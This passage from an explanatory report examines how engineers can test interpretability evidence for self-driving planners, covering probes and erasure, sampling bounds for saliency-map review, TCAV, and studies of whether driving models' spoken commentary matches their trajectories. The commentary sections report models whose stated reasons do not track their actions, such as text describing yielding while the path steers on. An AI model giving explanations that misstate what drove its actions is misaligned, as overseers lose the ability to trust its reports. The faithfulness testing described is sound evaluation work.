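If the maps did well in these trials, the developer could apply their error rate to scenes that nobody has re-rendered. If they did no better than the edge detector, the developer should drop them and rely on the reruns.

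### Decodable and used

A linear probe for pedestrians computes

P(pedestrian) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of internal features for a scene, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new scenes, a pedestrian's presence is decodable from h. The planner may still ignore this information, in the same way that a recording can contain a conversation that nobody listens to.

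A probe's accuracy may also reflect what the probe itself learned, because a large enough probe can memorise labels that have nothing to do with what the network has learned. In 2019, the language researchers John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, kept that label fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising the labels. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real property minus the second probe's accuracy on the control task.

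For driving, engineers could assign a random yes or no to each recorded location and test the probe on new frames from the same locations. Suppose a large probe is right about pedestrians 96% of the time and about the random labels 91% of the time. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only five percentage points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network. A smaller probe that scored 94% and 55% would be much better evidence that the network's features make pedestrians easy to detect, but it wouldn't show that the planner uses those features.

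To find that out, engineers can erase what the probe reads and run the rest of the network on the altered features:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Engineers can test whether the planner uses the information a linear probe reads by removing the probe's direction w from the network's activation h. In the edited activation h′, w · h′ is zero, so the probe gives the same answer for every scene, while the rest of h is unchanged. If a car that had planned to slow no longer plans to, the planner probably used information along that direction. If it still plans to slow, the information may remain elsewhere in h, so engineers should train a fresh probe on h′ and keep erasing until no new probe beats chance.

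Erasure can also make it seem that the network uses a pedestrian signal when it doesn't. Any large enough change to the features may disrupt the driving plan, so engineers need to compare the result with erasing random directions. *SteerCheck* (2026), which studies language models, argues that giving the random changes the same length is not enough and recommends matching interventions by how much they disturb the model's output overall. The erased direction may also carry something that usually accompanies pedestrians, such as crosswalk stripes, in which case erasing it removes both.

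Driving research has begun to use interventions of this sort. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained probes to predict where surrounding vehicles would go. It then added a probe's direction for a different future position to one vehicle's features, to test whether the car's own plan would adapt. The study reads that plan with another probe, so a change in the reading is only indirect evidence of a change in the path. The feature edits in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* provide more direct evidence, since they shifted the planned position, curvature and braking. This shows that the planner can respond to those features, but showing that it relies on them in ordinary scenes would require removing them and seeing the plan change.

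With all of these checks in place, a pedestrian probe could support a short branch of a safety argument:

- Claim: in recorded dusk scenes, the planner slows because its features represent a pedestrian.
  - The features carry that information. Evidence: the probe's accuracy on new scenes and its selectivity.
  - The probe reads pedestrians and not stripes. Evidence: its accuracy on empty crossings and on pedestrians away from crossings.
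  - The planner uses the information. Evidence: the slowing disappears after erasure but not after matched random changes.

This would support claim 1.2, that the car slows because of the pedestrian, much better than counting where high saliency scores fall. The evidence would apply only to one version of the network and to scenes like those tested. It would not show that the car slows early enough, since a planner can use the right information and still brake too late.

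Without the erasure result, the probe is evidence only that the information was present. A negative probe result is still useful. If a range of well-trained probes cannot detect the pedestrian in a layer that all the camera information must pass through, the planner probably cannot either, and the engineers have a specific perception failure to reproduce on the track.

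## Whether a driving model's commentary tracks its actions

Engineers have to interpret probes and saliency maps, but commentary comes in plain sentences, and developers promote it as an aid to safety work. NVIDIA says on its *LLM Info* page about Alpamayo, its family of driving VLAs, that the models' explanations make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". In *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), NVIDIA adds that the explanations improve safety auditing and build trust.

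In 2023 the British company Wayve announced that LINGO-1, which it had trained on the spoken commentary of expert drivers, "can explain the reasoning behind driving actions". LINGO-1 commented on driving but did not control the car. Its successor, Lingo-2, does both, and *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* (Wood, 2024) reports that its language is meant to help determine the driving as well as explain it. Manalu and colleagues also list EMMA, a Waymo model, among systems whose developers present generated text as explaining driving decisions.

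Suppose a model writes "slowing down, pedestrian about to cross" and the car slows. Whether the commentary tracks the action depends on three things:

- **Dependence:** if the text changed and the images stayed the same, would the trajectory change?
- **Grounding:** if the scene changed, would the text change to match?
- **Agreement:** does the trajectory carry out the manoeuvre that the text describes?

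A model can have one of these properties without the others. If a network computes both the sentence and the braking from the same camera features, the two may agree in nearly every scene even though the sentence has no effect on the braking. A car that turned left whenever its text read "right" would show dependence without agreement.

Commentary can also be accurate when the car's actions don't depend on it. A speedometer doesn't make a car move, but it is a good guide to speed because both depend on how fast the wheels turn. Commentary could work the same way if the features that produced the sentence also produced the manoeuvre. A developer who relies on this has to show that link by changing the scene and checking that the text and the trajectory respond together.

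### How the text reaches the planner

A driving model's architecture limits how much its text can affect its actions. AutoVLA plans with the text in its context, so the text can affect the path directly. In ORION, the text can affect the path only by changing the embedding that the planner receives. The Alpamayo models fall between these designs. A language model writes one sentence of reasons, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, and a separate network then generates the trajectory using the language model's internal state.

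OmniDrive's planner takes no input from the text, so editing the text could not change the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their experiments for this reason. Any agreement between OmniDrive's text and its trajectory must come from something the two share, such as the images.

A design document can show an assessor whether the parts of a model that produce commentary and actions are connected, but a connection doesn't guarantee that one depends on the other. Careful training text doesn't guarantee this either. *Alpamayo-R1* describes its training explanations as decision-grounded and causally linked, but those links concern the recorded manoeuvres, not the network's own planning.

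*SimLingo* (2025) tries to strengthen the connection between commentary and actions with a training task called Action Dreaming, a form of instruction following. If a model follows instructions, then language it is given can change its actions, but its own commentary might still have no effect on them.

### Editing the text while the images stay fixed

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST tested dependence directly. They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset. They also ran AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 on 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture, but Alpamayo-1.5 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

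In each scene the model first generated its own text. The researchers then altered the text, fed it back and let the model plan again from the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

- **Delete** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Swap** inserts the decision sentence from a different scene.
- **Mistake** uses a language model to rewrite the decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right.
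- **Negate** uses a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to carrying on at the same speed.

Let a_self be the trajectory that follows from the unedited text in scene s, and a_T the trajectory after edit T. The response to the edit is

d_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s))

where D is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. A model might react to any new wording, even if the meaning is unchanged, so the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the response to the paraphrase:

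Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and rewording it moves the path by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For a sense of scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. Dividing their average effects by these distances gives the following percentages:

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
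|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. This is poor evidence that they use the text's meaning, because an empty text may simply be an unfamiliar input, like a greyed-out patch in a camera image. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-R1 responded to one way of changing the decision but hardly to the other two, which is odd if its response depends on the decision itself.

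Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. The mistake edit had the largest effect, 0.64 metres on average along the path and 2.09 metres at its end. Manalu and colleagues stress that even this is less than a fifth of the effect of blanking.

Blanking the cameras gives a useful common scale, but it doesn't show how far the path would move if the model followed the text completely. NVIDIA gives Alpamayo-1.5's planning horizon as 6.4 seconds. A car that holds 10 metres per second for that long covers 64 metres, while one that brakes evenly to a stop covers 32. If the text changed from "keep speed" to "stop" and the model followed it completely, the endpoint would therefore move by 32 metres. Completely following a change between two small nudges might move it by only one. An average of 2.09 metres could mean that the model responded slightly in every scene or followed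 the text completely in a few. The measure also ignores direction, so a path that moved the wrong way would count as a response.

A weak response to edited commentary could be desirable. If the cameras show a pedestrian but the edited sentence describes a clear road, a safe planner should act on the camera images. But the manoeuvre then depends mainly on information from those images, and an assessor cannot treat the sentence as its cause.

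Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tried a similar substitution on a single scene. They replaced Alpamayo-1.5's text with rationales that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and the model's trajectory did not change. This is consistent with the KAIST averages, since a model may respond to the text in some scenes and ignore it in others.

### Training models with and without commentary

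Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, approached dependence through training. They took about 50,000 samples of recorded driving from the nuPlan dataset and had GPT-4.1 write an explanation of each human driver's path. They then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same material with different parts removed. One part was a text description of the car's speed, past positions and route. These are some of the nuPlan scores for three-second plans, where higher is better:

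| What the model had in training and testing | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, commentary | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images, commentary, motion and route without past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and commentary only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the commentary, or both the commentary and the cameras, made almost no difference, but removing the description of motion and route caused a large drop. Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that training produces commentary as a by-product and the plan comes mainly from the car's motion and route. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate plans and correctly formatted reasoning, did not raise the scores of the model with commentary.

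The comparison shows that these models don't need commentary to score well, but a model trained with commentary may still use it, because different versions may learn to plan in different ways. The test is also too easy to show whether a model uses its commentary. If a planner without cameras can score 92.5, most scenes must be ones in which a car can safely continue much as before, and commentary about a pedestrian would have little chance to help.

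Song and colleagues also edited a trained model's text, although Manalu and colleagues describe the study as lacking such a test. Song's team replaced the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. But two different paths can earn similar scores, so the KAIST measure of how far the path moves is more informative.

Their analysis of attention, the weights that a network gives to earlier parts of its input and output, fits the hypothesis less well. While generating a trajectory, the final layer of one model gave 27% of its attention to the motion and route, 19% to the commentary and under 2% to the images. Attention weights don't establish cause, but the 19% share suggests that the model didn't ignore the commentary.

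The clearest support comes from a test in which the researchers added a false sideways velocity, equal to a tenth of the car's speed, to the motion description. The endpoint of the plan moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice the error they would expect from a model that simply followed the false velocity. The images still showed the car's true position on the road, so the model was relying heavily on the motion description, which its commentary need not mention.

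### Changing the scene

To test grounding, Manalu and colleagues removed an object that the model's own text had cited as a reason for its action. They masked the object in every frame where it appeared and used an image-editing model to fill in the background. They chose the best of three editing models, based on five people's ratings of realism and of how cleanly each model removed things like shadows and reflections. After they discarded scenes where traces of the object remained, they had 157 removed objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

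When the models ran again on the edited images, their new text no longer cited the missing object as present or relevant. This is the most encouraging result in the study because it suggests that the text depended on what the cameras showed. However, the trajectories did not always carry out the manoeuvre described in the new text. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this failure but do not report how often it occurred.

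Text that stops mentioning a missing pedestrian has passed a fairly easy test. An assessor also wants to know whether the pedestrian was the reason for slowing, and for that the trajectory matters as much as the text. Removing the pedestrian from the crossing scene could have four outcomes:

| | The car still slows | The car no longer slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Text still cites a pedestrian** | The text is not grounded, and the car didn't need the pedestrian to slow | The pedestrian mattered, but the text is not grounded |
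| **Text drops the pedestrian** | The text is grounded but gave a reason that wasn't needed for the slowing | The text named something that mattered |

The lower right outcome would support the commentary in that scene even if editing the text had no effect. But it would not show whether the car also needed the painted stripes.

The models seem to handle added objects less well than removed ones. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to insert hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 road scenes, and had another AI model, Gemini, judge the responses. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate in 16.9% of cases and its trajectory in 15.4%, but in only 4.6% were both appropriate and correctly linked by the text. If the two were independent, both would be appropriate in about 2.6% of cases.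 In one scene with an added cyclist, the model's text described a plan to yield, but its trajectory steered without slowing. None of the models had trained on generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the figures as a rough indication of robustness rather than a measure of driving ability.

Commentary can also mention a real object but misstate its effect on the car. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes to test whether models could distinguish objects that were affecting the car, objects that might soon do so and objects that were merely visible. Random guessing would score 45.8%. The best of 13 models scored 70.6%, while Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, although the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. The ten driving models tended to treat prominent but irrelevant objects as causes, whereas the three general-purpose models tended towards the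 opposite error. A driving model might therefore give a parked van as a reason for slowing when the van did not affect the manoeuvre.

Chembu and colleagues also report that models that answered questions more accurately did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between accuracy and trajectory error was −0.1, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether any one of them uses its own text. Scores for text alone can't show this either, including the 74.2 that NVIDIA reports for Alpamayo on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes.

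### Left, right and the curve of the road

Manalu and colleagues checked whether a model's text agreed with its trajectory. They took the scenes in which the unedited text gave a definite direction, left or right, and recorded which side of the vehicle's initial line of travel the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Scenes that agree | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
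|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

ORION committed to a side too rarely to give a result. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, even though changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. The text and path probably agree because the same inputs produce both. One of those inputs may be the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives with the images, since an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a left turn.

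For the Alpamayo models, the stated side predicted the endpoint no better than a coin toss. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction carries almost no information about the path. But the endpoint may be a poor way to detect the manoeuvres that these models describe, which include small nudges within a lane. On a bend with radius R, a car that stays in its lane for a distance L ends up sideways of its original heading by roughly

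L² / 2R

At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in Alpamayo-1.5's 6.4-second horizon. On a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, it finishes about 4.1 metres to the left without changing lanes. If it also nudges half a metre to the right to pass a cyclist, it finishes 3.6 metres to the left, and the test records a contradiction even though the text correctly described the nudge. On a straight road, the car may nudge around a stopped truck and return to its lane before the 6.4 seconds are over, so its final position barely differs from what it would have been without the nudge.

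Foutter and colleagues faced the same problem when they used Gemini to label manoeuvres. They warned in their instructions that a path on a curving road sweeps sideways even when the car keeps to its lane, so sideways distance alone doesn't show a manoeuvre. If bends mostly determined the endpoints and curved left about as often as right, agreement would be close to 50% however faithful the text was. The Alpamayo results therefore don't show whether the text is unfaithful or the test is insensitive. AutoVLA's gap of 7 metres suggests that its text tends to mention left or right for larger manoeuvres, such as turns, which are easy to detect from an endpoint.

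Comparing two paths on the same road would remove the effect of the bend. Researchers could run each scene once with "nudge left" and once with "nudge right", then measure which path lay further to the left at each moment. Manalu and colleagues already have the edited texts for such a test, but they report only the size of the change. One of their examples avoids the effect of the bend. After an object disappeared from the images, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while its path stayed roughly the same.

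Song and colleagues found a stronger contradiction when they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past positions. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but the text still gave reasons for the original one. This happened in every sample they inspected from their model trained with reinforcement learning. The input was artificial, but the disagreement here comes from a controlled change rather than the shape of the road.

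### Why consistent text can still be unfaithful

Even if better measurement showed that a model's text and trajectory always agree, the text might still be unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the model's decisions. Describing the scene might improve driving by drawing out useful features, even if the stated reason did not determine the path.

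Foutter and colleagues tested whether better text goes with better driving by comparing versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, using 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the text had changed and whether each version's text fitted the scene, and they checked which version's path was closer to the recorded one. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text had also improved, but the later version often planned better even when its text was unchanged or worse. Some of the six categories contain few samples, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between text quality and driving inconclusive.

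Their formal argument treats the model's reasoning as a chain. The observation o leads to a scene description z₁, then a justification z₂, then a named manoeuvre z₃ and finally a trajectory a. They call a model mechanistically faithful if each link acts only through the next, so that overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" produces a right turn. A consistency check R(u, v) equals 1 when a later item v fits an earlier item u, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the checks gives a score for the whole output:

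F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

F is 1 only if every pair is consistent. Foutter and colleagues prove that, with perfect checks, a mechanistically faithful model always has F = 1. In such a model each item comes from the one before it, so neighbouring items must be consistent. The justification affects the trajectory only through the named manoeuvre, so those two must also be consistent.

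Consistency between a model's commentary and its actions is necessary for this kind of faithfulness but not sufficient. A network could brake whenever it detects painted stripes and then search the image for a plausible reason. It would describe a crossing with a pedestrian, give the pedestrian as its reason for slowing, name the manoeuvre "yield" and slow. It would pass every consistency check, although the pedestrian had no effect on the braking.

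The proof assumes that each step follows from the last in the ordinary meaning of the words, as well as being caused by it. A car that always turned left after generating "turn right" would have a causal link from text to trajectory, yet it would fail the check. The definition is also very demanding. The word "yield" cannot specify a path through 64 points, so any practical planner must also use information about the road. Commentary that was one of several real causes would fail the definition but could still be useful to an assessor.

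### What an assessor may infer today

Commentary that mentions a pedestrian is some evidence that information about the pedestrian reached the part of the network that writes text. The object-removal results support this inference for three models in ordinary scenes, but the inserted-hazard results are a reason not to extend it to rare scenes. The planner may not have used the information, just as it may not use information that an accurate probe detects. A failure to mention the pedestrian is weaker evidence that the information was missing, since a one-sentence explanation leaves out most of what the cameras show.

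Agreement between the commentary and the manoeuvre is weak evidence that the commentary is faithful. Suppose faithful commentary agrees with the trajectory in every scene, and commentary with no influence on the trajectory agrees in 93%, about the rate for AutoVLA on DriveLM. One agreeing scene then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.93, or about 1.08, in favour of faithfulness. A clear contradiction is much more informative. If the text reads "yielding to cyclist" and the planned speed rises, the text cannot be a faithful account of that plan. Commentary can therefore alert engineers to a specific scene to rerun, just as a saliency map that looks wrong can.

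No published result justifies using commentary to support a claim such as "the car slows because of the pedestrian". To support that claim, a developer would need to remove the pedestrian, the stripes and other candidate causes from many scenes and show that the text and trajectory change together. If the developer also claims that the text guides planning, editing the text should move the path in the direction the new words describe.

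The developer would also have to test the network that drives the car. NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-side teachers, and Converge Digest reports that developers distil them into production networks instead of running them in vehicles. Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. The production network may copy the teacher's manoeuvres while computing them differently, so even a faithful explanation from the teacher might not explain why the car slowed down.

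## Whether explanations of single scenes support claims about all driving conditions

Even a faithful explanation of the network that drives the car covers only the scene it explains. A saliency map concerns one moment of camera input, while a safety case covers the whole operational design domain (ODD). Suppose a developer computes maps for 300 scenes and reviewers find no wrong reliance in any of them. Wrong reliance here means that the planner's action depended on something like the painted stripes when it should have depended on the pedestrian. To conclude that the car is safe throughout its ODD, the developer needs four premises:

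1. The 300 scenes represent the ODD.
2. The maps are faithful enough to reveal wrong reliance.
3. The reviewers would recognise it.
4. A planner that relies on the right things drives safely.

### What 300 clean scenes can show

Assume for now that the maps and the reviewers are perfect. The formula that RAND applied to miles without a fatality then also works for scenes without wrong reliance. If n randomly drawn scenes are all clean, the upper bound on the rate p of wrong reliance, at 95% confidence, is

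p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this upper bound is 0.99%, so the developer can be 95% confident that wrong reliance occurs in at most about 1% of scenes.

The bound holds only if the scenes are independent random draws. Frames from one drive share the same weather and light, and often the same road. If the 300 frames come from 30 drives, and frames from the same drive always give the same result, the effective sample size is 30 and the bound rises to 9.5%. Scenes that engineers picked because they looked interesting don't support any bound.

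The 1% bound also applies to the average over the ODD. Suppose 0.01% of scenes have a low sun reflecting off a wet road. The planner could go wrong in every one of them without exceeding the bound. A random sample of 300 scenes has a 3% chance of including even one, and the developer would need about 30,000 scenes for a 95% chance.

### What maps and reviewers miss

Now suppose that a case of wrong reliance shows up in the map, and the reviewer recognises it, with a combined probability s. A clean sample then limits p × s, and the bound on p becomes

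p = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / s

If reviewers find no problem in 300 scenes, the upper bound on how often the planner relies on the wrong thing is about 2% if they catch half of such cases, and about 10% if they catch a tenth. Developers can measure s, the share that reviewers catch, only by mixing in scenes where they know that the planner relied on the wrong thing. An average s can also mislead. Reviewers who always catch reliance on a roadside sign but never catch reliance on background blur might average 50%, yet a clean sample from them would put no limit on how often the planner relies on blur. The experiments with planted cues suggest that blur is a realistic example.

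Unlike failure counts, maps can reveal a car's reliance on stripes at painted crossings where it behaves correctly. Even if reviewers noticed the problem in only one map in 20, independently each time, 60 maps would give them a 95% chance of noticing it at least once. This is the best reason to think explanations of ordinary scenes can warn of failures in unusual ones.

The advantage disappears if the problem arises only in the unusual scenes. If a planner relies on the pedestrian except when glare washes out the image, all 300 maps made in good light will look reassuring. The maps are also unlikely to be independent, since a method that cannot reveal a cue in one map will probably miss it in all 60.

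### From wrong reliance to failure rates

A safety case needs an upper bound on how often the car does something dangerous, which can differ from how often its planner relies on the wrong feature. A planner that slows for crosswalk stripes instead of the pedestrian is harmless wherever the stripes are visible, and one that relies on the pedestrian may still brake too late.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an illustrative target for a component that recognises stop signs. The component may miss at most 0.2% of signs without warning the rest of the system, and the developer must show this with 99.99% confidence. On a representative test set of 100,000 images with stop signs, that means fewer than 149 such misses. Other parts of the car may reduce the danger further.

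At the same confidence level, 300 clean maps show only that the rate of wrong reliance is below 3%, 15 times the target of 0.2%. Reaching the target would take about 4,600 clean maps if reviewers catch every case and about 9,200 if they catch half. Having people study 4,600 maps is harder than testing the component on 4,600 images.

Kläs and colleagues also allow for inputs outside the intended scope, such as French road scenes for a component meant for Germany. They count every such input as a failure because nobody can test these inputs representatively. If 0.05% of inputs are out of scope, the allowance for failures on German roads falls from 0.2% to 0.15%. A developer could likewise assume wrong reliance in all ODD conditions missing from the map sample. If these conditions made up 1% of driving, a 1% bound on wrong reliance would become 2%.

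Safety claims about fatal crashes involve far lower rates. Suppose the car meets one pedestrian per mile and relies on the wrong thing in 1% of these encounters. To match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, no more than about one in 900,000 of those cases could end in a death. The maps don't show how many would. The developer would have to find out how often wrong reliance leads to a failure to brake, and how often the car's other safeguards then fail too.

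### How far one explanation reaches

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation of a single input as a region around that input and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's output within the region. For a gradient map, the rule is linear and the region is a small ball around the image, so one map can support claims only about inputs very close to that image.

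Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who sees only recorded inputs with the model's outputs and explanations. To check a rule, this auditor needs other recorded inputs from the same region. They prove that the number of inputs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the data that each region covers. If a region covers one scene in a million, the auditor needs roughly a million scenes.

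An explanation may apply to only a tiny region of inputs when those inputs have many dimensions. In one constructed example with d input dimensions, a linear explanation either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 11 dimensions, that limit is about one input in 59,000, and a camera image can have millions of dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect real saliency maps to apply to similarly tiny regions, because the linear rule behind one photograph's map would hardly ever work for another natural photograph. They argue this from published examples and did not measure it. Their proofs apply only to yes-or-no classifiers, and their framework does not cover SHAP.

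An assessor with access to the planner can test an explanation more thoroughly, because they can edit the scene and rerun the planner on it as often as they like. But those reruns only check the explanation near that one scene, and extending the result to other scenes still requires a representative sample. *XAudit* (2022) offers more support for using explanations in audits. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the theoretical worst cases remained bad. It leaves audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, and explanations of driving planners are at best approximate.

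### Scoring a concept over a whole dataset

TCAV avoids reading maps one at a time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it partly because people who want to draw a conclusion about a whole class of images from saliency maps have to assess every image by hand. To test whether a planner's braking depends on painted stripes, engineers would proceed as follows:

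1. Collect pictures with stripes and random pictures for comparison, and record the network's activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets. The probe's direction v represents the concept.
3. For each scene x in which the planner slows, calculate how the braking signal would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.
4. Report the share of scenes in which the signal would rise.

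If f(x) is the list of activations and h turns them into the braking signal, then

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of scenes with S(x) > 0) / (number of scenes)

Any set of pictures yields a direction, even if that direction is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They report that TCAV closely tracked the right answer on a dataset where they approximately knew it.

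Suppose the signal would rise in 820 of 1,000 scenes, for a score of 0.82. The score describes the planner's behaviour over the whole set, which no single map can do. But it counts only the direction of the change. Stripes that slightly increase braking in every scene would score 1, while stripes that cause the braking in 40% of scenes and slightly reduce it in the rest would score 0.4. Kim and colleagues note that engineers could use the size of the change instead. Either version measures the effect of a small change in the activations, so it may not predict what happens when the paint is missing.

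The direction may also represent more than the concept it is labelled with. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found that concept directions can mix related concepts. If most pictures with stripes also contain pedestrians, the score for stripes will partly measure the response to people. The paper also found that directions for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently, and that a direction learned from stripes on the left of the image may represent only stripes on the left. In a skin cancer example, the choice of comparison pictures substantially changed what a direction meant.

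Nicolson and colleagues still recommend the method, provided that engineers test several layers, compare related concepts and check whether position matters. Dependence on position could even be useful in driving, for example to test whether a planner responds equally to pedestrians on the left and right kerbs. However, TCAV can only test for concepts that someone has thought to collect pictures of.

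### Dividing the ODD by condition

A score over the whole dataset can hide differences between conditions. The 0.82 for stripes might combine 0.80 in daylight with 1.00 at dusk, if dusk scenes make up a tenth of the set. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the ODD into conditions and assessing each separately.

Random sampling yields too few scenes from rare conditions to support a claim about each one. A condition that makes up 1% of driving will appear in about three of 300 random scenes. Even if all three are clean, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of wrong reliance in that condition is below 63%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 clean scenes from each condition. Four kinds of light, four kinds of weather and five kinds of road make 80 combinations, which would require 24,000 scenes with one map each. At two minutes per map, the review would take 800 hours.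 For 95% confidence that all 80 bounds hold at once, each combination needs 735 scenes, which raises the total to 58,800.

The groups also have to cover the conditions that matter. If nobody lists worn paint as a condition, crossings with worn paint will be scattered through the other groups in small numbers. Clustering the maps doesn't require a list of conditions and can help engineers find flaws, but the size of a cluster shows how common a problem is only if the scenes were a random sample.

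### Predicting planning errors from the shape of a map

Yang and colleagues tested whether simple statistics of saliency maps could predict when an end-to-end planner would make a dangerous plan. Let ŷ be the path planned from the full images. For any set of image regions, they measure

sufficiency = −‖(path with only those regions visible) − ŷ‖

necessity = ‖(path with those regions masked) − ŷ‖

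A good explanation scores high on both. The search repeatedly adds the region that most increases a weighted sum of the two, and this increase becomes the region's score. The result is one map across six cameras, which they reduce to three numbers:

- **Attribution entropy** is −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of the total score. It is low when a few pixels hold most of the total.
- **Within-camera spatial variance** measures how widely the scores spread around their centre in each image.
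- **The cross-camera Gini coefficient** measures how unevenly the total is divided among the cameras. It is 0 if all six have equal shares and 0.83 if one has everything.

The idea is that a plan is fragile if it depends on a small area or a single camera, because an obstruction could change it. But none of the three numbers measures what the planner relied on, so a planner that used only the stripes could have the same values as one that used only the pedestrian.

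Yang and colleagues ran three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on 150 recorded driving sequences from the nuScenes dataset. They combined the three numbers in a logistic regression to predict whether the planned path would overlap an obstacle. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colliding plan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, they also predicted overlap from the number of visible objects, how widely the objects were spread and how unevenly the cameras saw them.

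| What the prediction used | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object layout | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Map statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Map statistics, on held-out sequences | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| Map statistics from RISE, another saliency method | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Ten further scene measures | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Ten further scene measures and map statistics | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

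The held-out results come from fitting the regression on 80% of the sequences and testing it on the rest, averaged over 20 random splits. The scores hardly changed, so the regression had not simply memorised its data. But the held-out sequences came from the same dataset, so the result supports extending the method to similar scenes, not to new cities, cameras or weather.

The ten further measures included the car's speed, the number of objects within five metres and the number of approaching vehicles. For BridgeAD and UniAD, these measures scored much closer to the map statistics than object layout did, although adding the maps still raised the AUROC by about 0.1. The 0.477 for GenAD is hard to interpret, because the car's speed alone scored 0.648 and a regression that includes speed should normally do about as well.

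Yang and colleagues left out measures based on the planned path, or on how close other road users would later come, because these nearly duplicate the errors they were trying to predict. Leaving them out makes sense for studying whether maps contain information about risk. A developer choosing a warning system would still want to compare maps with these measures, since checking the planned path against detected objects takes much less computation than producing a map.

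The test was also open-loop, so no car followed the planned path. A "collision" meant that the path overlapped an object in a recording. On the road, a car replans many times a second and other people react to it, so some of these collisions would never happen. Small errors could also build up into crashes that would not show up in any single plan.

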